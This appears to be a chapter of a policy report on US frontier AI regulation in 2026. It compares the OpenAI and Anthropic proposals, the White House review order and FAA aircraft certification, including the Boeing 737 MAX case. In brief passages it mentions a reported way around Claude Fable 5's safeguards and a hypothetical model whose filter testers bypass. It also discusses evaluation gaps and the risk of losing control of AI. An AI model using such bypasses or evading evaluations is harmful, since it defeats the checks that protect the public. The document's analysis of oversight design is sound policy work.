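Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its launch had caused no disaster. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached one conclusion about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws and another about its ability to find them.

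Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks for exploits into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. If the trend had continued, other frontier models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, so restricting the model could give defenders months but probably not years.

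The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

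The uncertainty does not undermine Anthropic's decision in April to restrict the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons, and Epoch AI found a clear jump in that skill.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further, writing that biological risks might soon follow those to computer security. Mythos Preview is strong evidence about hacking, but it isn't direct evidence about pathogens or models escaping control, and for those Amodei relies on a forecast. Mythos Preview also complicates the case for a veto, because defenders can use the same skill to find the flaws they need to fix. An agency that could only approve or forbid the model would have had to choose between helping attackers and leaving those flaws in place. Anthropic chose a limited release, though no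 law required it to. The argument for a law is that the next developer with such a model may be less careful, and Anthropic warned in April that these abilities would soon spread.

### The White House considers approval before release

On his first day in office, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests. In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering compulsory oversight of new models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) called this a sharp reversal. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a related plan under which the Pentagon would test models meant for government use. Officials disagreed about how far to go. Some wanted the government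 to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went furthest in public, saying on 6 May that risky models should go through a process and be released once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

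Officials then drafted an order that instead set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any power to require licences. Even so, Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become, in practice, a licence that companies needed, and that the delays would help China. Trump's supporters were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged the president to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

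Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the government and developer choose together. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

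The scheme fits Mythos Preview closely because it gives defenders early access and bases its threshold on what a model can do. It has no equivalent provisions for biological weapons. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a source of such a power, but Congress could still create one.

Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer, who had opposed an "FDA for AI" from the start, doubted that the order would stay voluntary and expected officials to use it to extend their control.

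### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. OpenAI welcomed the order as an important step and wanted Congress to go further by making CAISI's tests compulsory, but without a power to block a release.

OpenAI says it chose this design because it wants several sources of expertise, with no single "institutional gatekeeper", and because it wants to protect iterative deployment, its term for releasing improved versions in quick succession. CAISI would therefore set thresholds for when a new version needs a new evaluation.

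The rest of the blueprint would cover some of what a test before release would miss. Every year, an independent auditor would check whether the company had complied with its own safety framework and the law. Private assessors certified by CAISI would examine developers periodically and report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers. They would start with powerful models that a company uses only internally and with progress towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. Companies would remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for those that had followed the rules.

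### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic released a stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June and published its Advanced AI Framework together with Amodei's essay the next day. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

In the essay where he calls for strict rules on AI, Amodei also calls for faster drug approval. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, with fewer failures, and worries that a seven- or eight-year approval process would delay them. The two positions are compatible because he thinks that drug regulators are too pessimistic about upcoming products and that AI has hardly any regulators. But his complaint about drug approval is also a warning for AI regulation, because rules written for one stage of a technology can outlast the assumptions behind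 them.

The framework applies only to developers above its thresholds for training compute and for revenue or research spending. It names four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Anthropic would require a developer to

- publish a safety framework and certify every year that it has followed it;
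- publish a system card, meaning a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, when it gives the public a model that is materially more capable or less protected than its earlier ones;
- publish a risk report at least every six months on all four risks, covering the models it sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally;
- report serious incidents to the government within 15 days, including the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has yet been hurt;
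- engage at least one independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment.

The evaluator's published review would cover whether the company had hidden too much and whether the evaluator agreed with its conclusions about risk.

A government agency would read all this and look for one of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
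2. The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's review found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

Any of these would let the agency seek remedies, from fines to limits on a model already in use. Even if lawmakers required it to go to court for each remedy, it could impose provisional measures when a catastrophe was imminent. Those measures would lapse after a set time unless a court upheld them.

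### One model, two procedures

Suppose Heron is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Its developer finishes training on 1 March and plans to release the model to the public on 1 April. The filter stops most requests for exploits, but the company's testers get past it about once in 50 attempts.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would receive Heron before its release. The blueprint leaves CAISI's deadline to Congress, so this example assumes 30 days. CAISI's scientists also get past the filter, and on 25 March they recommend that the company rebuild the filter before release. The company may still release Heron on 1 April if it publishes the finding and its response. If CAISI is busy with two other models and misses the deadline, the public gets no warning. The ban on unevaluated systems in government gives the company a commercial reason to want the evaluation finished. As written, though,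 the ban requires only that an evaluation take place, so one with a bad result would satisfy it.

Under Anthropic's framework, Heron's developer could release the model on 1 April with a system card that describes the leaky filter. In this example, the company's next risk report is due in July, and the evaluator publishes its review in September, calling the risk significant. That is a violation of the fourth kind, so the agency sues, and a court restricts access to Heron in October, six months after release. The court can also forbid the company to release any further covered model until it has solved the problem. That order would be a real veto on Heron's successor, but it would come too late to stop Heron's release.

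The agency could act much sooner if the company's own risk assessment described the danger as "significant", which gives the company a reason to choose a milder word such as "moderate". The framework would punish misleading statements, but "significant" has no agreed meaning, so it would be hard to prove that the milder word was misleading.

Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, so neither OpenAI's proposed compulsory evaluation nor Anthropic's proposed duty to publish a system card would clearly have applied to it in April. The evaluation comes before "public release", and the duty to publish begins when a company offers a model for general access. Anthropic's six-monthly report and OpenAI's periodic assessments would have covered the model eventually. Only the White House's voluntary scheme is timed for the weeks before partners get access.

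### Approval, or a power to act on violations?

Amodei's comparison with aviation and his call to block unsafe releases both suggest that the government would approve models before release, since it can only block a release that has not happened yet. But the framework gives the government power to act on violations. It sets no waiting period before release and does not require anyone in government to declare a model safe. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which comes out on a fixed schedule, not when a model is ready. The violation concerning danger covers models "as deployed".

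Congress could turn the framework into something close to an approval system by requiring the evaluator's review before general release. Releasing a model without one would then be a violation of the first kind, and the agency could ask a court to stop it. A favourable review would still come from a private body unless Congress gave the job to an agency. Amodei leaves both possibilities open.

The 1938 drug law combined a waiting period with a government power to object. Of these, OpenAI's blueprint includes only the waiting period and Anthropic's framework includes only a power to object, so a law that combined the two would closely resemble the 1938 law.

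Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter version of its proposal and tighten it as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced. This is a legitimate reason for the weaker text, because a compulsory review before release would be dangerous if nobody were competent to carry it out. Either no model could be released or every review would be a formality. But the proposal is considerably weaker than the system that certifies aircraft, which matters to anyone who supports it because flying is safe.

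### Who would do the testing?

Amodei writes that a government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise private organisations to evaluate models against set standards and inspect those organisations' work. He calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach. Evaluators would compete on speed, price and skill, and the government would supervise a few evaluators instead of testing every model.

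Anthropic calls the search for a lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping". Suppose three licensed evaluators had a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of calling Heron's risk significant. A developer free to choose would pick the most lenient, so the chance of a bad review would be 30%. If the government assigned an evaluator at random, the chance would double to 60%. The gap would probably widen over time, because the strict evaluator would lose customers and have to relax its standards or close. Anthropic suggests random assignment, public ratings, a common fund, and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff may take jobs with developers. It presents most of these safeguards as possibilities, but a law that created a market for evaluators without them would lose much of the benefit of outside review.

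The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market is needed. Its June markup addresses OpenAI's blueprint, which also relies on private assessors. Governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too much work to do themselves, as in the federal programme that checks cloud computing services, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could also start sooner, work more easily with classified information and avoid depending on fees from the companies they judge. The institute accepts that the work could grow as the number of model versions increases, and that a mix of government and private assessors might then make sense.

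This is a good argument for the near term, and events support it. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview before its deployment and published useful results. Anthropic already submits its models to that institute and to CAISI before deployment. The main obstacle is pay. A House discussion draft from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and according to the markup, the cost of hiring experts away from AI companies will probably be a tighter limit than computing costs.

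### Yardsticks that do not exist

The markup's deeper criticism is that most of the duties the blueprint lists depend on things that nobody has built. Researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. Several duties also depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define. Definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

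OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements together with the companies. According to the markup, this risks regulatory capture, because whoever designs the benchmark effectively decides what counts as dangerous. The markup recommends published methods, independent checks and final authorship by the public body.

Displacing state laws too early would make the problem worse. The blueprint would have federal law displace state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. But building a testing agency takes years, far longer than passing a law that overrides the states. If Congress overrode them first, California's disclosure law would lose its force before anything replaced it. Anthropic's framework opposes displacing state law unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. That guards against the gap only partly, because a federal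 law could meet this standard before the agency has any staff.

The markup also proposes giving CAISI a limited extension if it runs out of time, instead of automatically letting the company release the model. The developer would know the longest possible delay, and models would no longer go untested because CAISI was overloaded.

Most of this applies to Anthropic's framework as well. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluators "does not yet exist", but its framework would require developers to engage a qualified evaluator within six months. If too few exist by then, companies would commit the second violation through no fault of their own, or the agency would have to lower its standard for "qualified". Tests are also immature for three of the four risks. The exception is hacking, which the AI Security Institute's results show a competent laboratory can already measure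 reasonably well, but those tests are nearing the limit of what they can measure and nobody has agreed on a pass mark. A law that began with hacking and added the other risks as tests matured would fit the evidence better than one that covered all four from the start, though it would leave biological weapons, where a mistake could be far deadlier, to voluntary measures for longer.

### A model withdrawn without a law

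Before Congress could act on either proposal, the government forced a frontier model off the market (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model open to the public. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawing them. In mid-June the administration imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it removed public access everywhere.

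Officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation and a new safeguard against the reported weakness, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider.

The government had used its trade powers in place of a power to stop models, with no published test, no set procedure and a standard that perhaps no developer could meet. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Its own framework might have prevented this intervention. Under the option that limits the agency to listed violations, a report from another company would not have been enough to justify action, and officials would have had to wait until an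 evaluator or Anthropic itself found a significant risk. That limit would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would also have left Fable 5 online for some time if Jassy's warning had been as serious as officials feared.

OpenAI had a similar experience at the end of the month. It had planned an ordinary release of its GPT-5.6 models, but at the White House's request offered them only to a small group of organisations the White House had vetted. Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred method. The blueprint OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier would have left the decision on how to release the models to the company.

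## How aircraft certification developed and how it works

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market without a published test or a set procedure. Aviation, which Anthropic cited that month as an example for AI regulation, has long had both. An aircraft maker learns in advance which rules its design must meet, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to approve the design or later ground the aircraft. Flying on US airlines has become very safe under this system. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

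### The accidents behind the laws

Fatal crashes were routine in the early 1920s. According to the FAA, aviation leaders urged Congress to act because they believed aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and foster air commerce. The Commerce Department therefore both promoted and regulated aviation, as the Atomic Energy Commission later did with reactors.

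In 1931 an airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people aboard, including the famous football coach Knute Rockne. Four years later another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Commerce Department investigated that accident and mostly faulted the airline, but a Senate committee faulted the department, which ran the radio beacons that guided the pilots. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved safety regulation to an independent authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt partly reversed this by returning certification to the Commerce Department.

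On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two collisions between civil and military aircraft followed in the spring of 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. That August, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the FAA as an independent agency. The FAA became part of the new Department of Transportation in 1967. It kept a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a crash in Florida killed 110 people.

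The collisions exposed poor traffic control rather than poor aircraft design, and certification was already 30 years old when the FAA began operating. This history is better evidence for having an independent regulator than for any particular way of approving products.

### From a design to an aircraft in service

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), written for Congress, describes the three certificates a new airliner needs. The type certificate, which covers the design, takes the longest to obtain.

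The company and the agency first agree on the certification basis, which is the list of rules that apply to the design. Most of them come from a standing rulebook for airliners. If a design has a novel feature that the rulebook does not cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" intended to make it equally safe. Automation and flight-control software have made these more common. (*Certified Safe* borrows the certification basis for its AI scheme.)

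The company then shows by calculation, inspection or test that it complies with each rule. The wings, for example, must last three seconds without breaking under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they snapped, at 154% of the greatest expected load. The company must also show that a full cabin of passengers can get out in the dark within 90 seconds, using half the exits. FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate.

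A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely. A company that modifies a certified aircraft can apply to amend the certificate, and generally has to show only that the changes meet current rules. The FAA can make exceptions to this requirement. It first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and had amended the certificate about a dozen times by 2021.

Before issuing a production certificate, the FAA reviews the company's manufacturing process and quality system to establish that the company can build the approved design reliably. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

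Airlines and repair stations must report serious defects they find in service. If the FAA sees a dangerous pattern, it issues an airworthiness directive, which orders operators to inspect, repair or replace a part, or to stop flying. In November 2025 an engine tore away from a UPS cargo plane in Kentucky, and the crash killed the three crew and more than ten people on the ground. Within days the FAA grounded all aircraft of that type for inspection. The FAA can therefore withhold permission before a product is released and stop its use afterwards, which are the two powers at issue in the AI debate.

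### One failure in a billion hours

Designers cannot make every part perfectly reliable, so the FAA sets stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. The table gives the highest acceptable average probability for each level of failure severity. It also shows the matching level under DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software that the FAA accepts, and the number of objectives developers must meet at that level.

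| Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous: a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

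Regulators derived the last probability from the accident record. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. New designs were to do no worse. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

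10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

No company can prove by flying that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without the failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate by combining the failure rates of individual parts, as they do for reactors, and they duplicate important parts to lower it. Under FAA guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

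The calculations can be badly wrong when the technology is new. The FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, and Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries gave off smoke in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. The FAA grounded the aircraft for three months.

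Software needs a different approach because it does not wear out. A mistake in the code is present from the start, and the program fails every time the triggering conditions occur, so a failure rate means little. DO-178C therefore regulates how companies write and check the code. Kierans and colleagues describe its core as documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. Each requirement must be traceable to specific lines of code and to tests of them, and no code may exist without a requirement. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These checks catch code that departs from its specification, but they cannot catch a specification that is itself dangerous.

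### Learning from failure

Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American air accidents, at first as part of the Transportation Department and since 1974 as a fully independent agency created by Congress. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. The FAA must reply to each recommendation within 90 days. Because the board does not certify aircraft, it has little reason to excuse the people who do. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

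Investigators also need to hear about near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, analyses them and publishes warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has received roughly two million reports. California's AI law, SB 53, mostly leaves out near misses like those pilots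 report to NASA.

### The safety record and its causes

Air travel has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded an airliner worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That makes flying about 39 times safer. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024.

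American airlines had an even better safety record. *Certified Safe*, written in 2024, counted only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure is out of date, because an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. In June 2025, an Air India crash killed 260.

Regulation explains only part of the improvement. Jet engines proved far more reliable than piston engines, and airlines wanted them because they were fast and cheap to run. Simulators, better weather forecasts and better teamwork in the cockpit also helped. But regulation and technology are hard to separate, because some of the best inventions became universal only when the government required them. After the 1974 crash near Washington, the FAA ordered airlines to fit devices that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground, and in 1987 Congress required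 equipment that warns of approaching aircraft.

Amateurs in the United States may build and fly their own aircraft without a type certificate. The NTSB found that in 2011 these aircraft made up nearly 10% of the country's private and other non-airline aircraft but accounted for 21% of that group's fatal accidents. This is what we would expect if certification works, but home builders also take risks that buyers of factory-built aircraft avoid, such as making the first test flight themselves.

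Barnett and Reig Torra found that between 2018 and 2022 the risk of death per boarding was about 36 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Airlines everywhere fly much the same certified Boeing and Airbus models, so design review cannot explain the gap. Differences in pilot training, maintenance, airports and airline supervision probably explain much of it, and national wealth affects all of these.

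Regulation's share was probably large, though nobody has a credible figure for it. Design certification accounted for only part of that share, so a country that copied certification alone should not expect the whole benefit.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA cannot check every calculation itself. Its certification service had about 1,350 staff in 2021 to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, according to Elias, and the office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40. The government has therefore relied on private individuals to inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who make official findings on the agency's behalf and are supposed to act independently of the company. The FAA used to appoint these people, and they reported to it, but under the new system Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

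In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on the 737. Their size and position made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

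Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. This goal affected what Boeing told the FAA, as *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed.

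Boeing's safety analysis rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major". On the scale above, that allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure. The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly, and federal guidance assumed they would do so within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four FAA representatives at Boeing who knew of this told the agency, and the rules did not require them to.

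In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time at low speeds. The earlier version could move it by 0.6 degrees. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describes an inquiry by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing sent the agency no documents describing it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

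On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely. The captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention that they had cut the power. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

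The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a malfunction but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading again triggered MCAS, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March. The aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once per event, and pilots must train in a simulator.

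### What the investigations found

The House committee's staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they considered captured by Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

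One party's staff wrote that report, but the inspector general supported much of it. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. It also found that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which may be the most worrying finding for anyone who wants to copy that process. In 2020, however, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had concluded that delegation was an effective part of a sound system.

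In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

An aircraft design that lets one failed sensor cause a crash violates the principle that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Some observers blamed the airlines for poor maintenance and inexperienced pilots. Lion Air's maintenance was poor, but three of the four pilots in the two crashes had each flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. Delegation made the design flaw harder to find, but FAA offices also failed to share information with one another. Even if the FAA had kept every task for itself, it would still have needed an engineer with the time to question Boeing's rating.

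### Has Congress repaired delegation?

In 2018 Congress had told the FAA to make full use of delegation. Two years later it changed course. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) requires companies to

- tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, report later changes to it, and describe it in the pilots' manual;
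- obtain the FAA's approval for each new member of a unit with delegated authority over design;
- give employees a confidential way to report hazards.

A company that knowingly withholds safety-critical information faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as under SB 53. The FAA must now check the assumptions about how people will react before it delegates the review of a critical design feature, unless the task is routine. Elias adds that the Act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA. These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS.

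The Act also ordered a review of Boeing by an expert panel, which held more than 250 interviews, according to AirInsight's *FAA Administrator’s report on Boeing*. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members but had not eliminated them.

A month before, a panel had blown out of the side of a two-month-old 737 MAX over Oregon because Boeing had delivered it without four bolts, a failure of production rather than design. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's oversight was not effective. The agency had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though its policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to look at, and rarely visited outside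 the Monday-to-Friday day shift. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which happen only on other shifts, and the FAA had no full list of those it had audited.

The FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The DOT Office of Inspector General criticised the FAA for having no criteria for returning that authority. The Office also found that FAA managers who began a request to expand the Boeing unit's functions did not know about open investigations into undue pressure in the unit.

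The FAA has since found a sensible way to test whether Boeing can resume issuing certificates for its aircraft. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the quality findings from Boeing's weeks and its own were comparable over eight months, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. This result is the FAA's own assessment, and it covers only the final check on a finished aircraft. The trial did not test whether Boeing's employees would now tell the FAA about a dangerous design.

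The FAA's own capacity is also in doubt. In March 2026 the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general testified that the agency had too few inspectors to easily complete all required inspections, and that it sometimes inspected remotely what inspectors would usually observe in person (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026). The inspector general's office still lists as open two of the 14 recommendations it made in 2021. One is to update the rule on changed products, under which Boeing certified the MAX as a version of a 1967 aircraft.

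## June to August 2026: the aviation comparison and its critics

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs because all are essential to the modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He picks the FAA as the agency to copy, without explaining why he prefers it to the others. Elsewhere in the essay he wants drug regulators to be faster and less sceptical, which may be why he doesn't choose the FDA. Another possible reason is that the FAA mainly asks whether an aircraft is safe, while the FDA also asks whether a drug works. That second test would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody could list everything it is supposed to do.

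Cars are the exception among his examples because American carmakers certify their own designs. The federal regulator can order a recall but does not approve a new model before sale. Anthropic's framework, which sets no waiting period before release, is closer to the system for cars than to the FAA's.

Amodei keeps the nuclear comparison for later. He thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse. He would lay the foundations for harsher rules now but wait to write them. This plan is risky by his own account, since he complains that legislation takes years and governments are already at least a year behind the technology.

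### From compute report to deployment card

*Certified Safe* shows what copying the FAA would involve. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, with authority over models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would go through five phases and need the agency's approval to move from one to the next.

1. *Ideation.* The developer discusses its plans informally with the agency and reports how much training compute it intends to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and leave the process here, though the agency can keep a smaller one with an unusual design.
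2. *Before training.* The developer applies for authorisation to train. It describes the model, the data, the schedule and its protection against theft, and forecasts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. A board of officials and outside experts checks all this.
3. *Training.* The developer tests saved copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, against the forecast. Meanwhile the agency draws up the certification basis, the list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
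4. *Showing compliance.* The developer runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy the list. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and may add its own. If Heron, the hypothetical model with the leaky filter, fails, its developer can change the model or ask for a narrower certificate, perhaps for vetted laboratories only.
5. *After release.* A deployment card states the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. The developer must repeat tests as new attack techniques appear, report incidents and admit inspectors.

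The checkpoint forecasts are the most original part of the design. Suppose Heron's developer predicts that the model will solve 20% to 30% of a set of virology tasks halfway through training, and it solves 45%. The developer must then revise its forecast and, if the new one is much higher, strengthen its security before continuing. In an extreme case, the board could halt training, for example if a model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through and seemed likely to improve much further. Developers would have a reason to forecast honestly, because they would risk a pause if they forecast too low and pay for unnecessary security if they forecast too high.

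A large forecasting error is itself a useful warning, because it means the developer does not understand what it is building. But *Certified Safe* concedes that the usual forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly. A forecast also covers only the skills somebody thought to include. Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking without any training for it, so a developer that forecast only virology skills would have had no warning.

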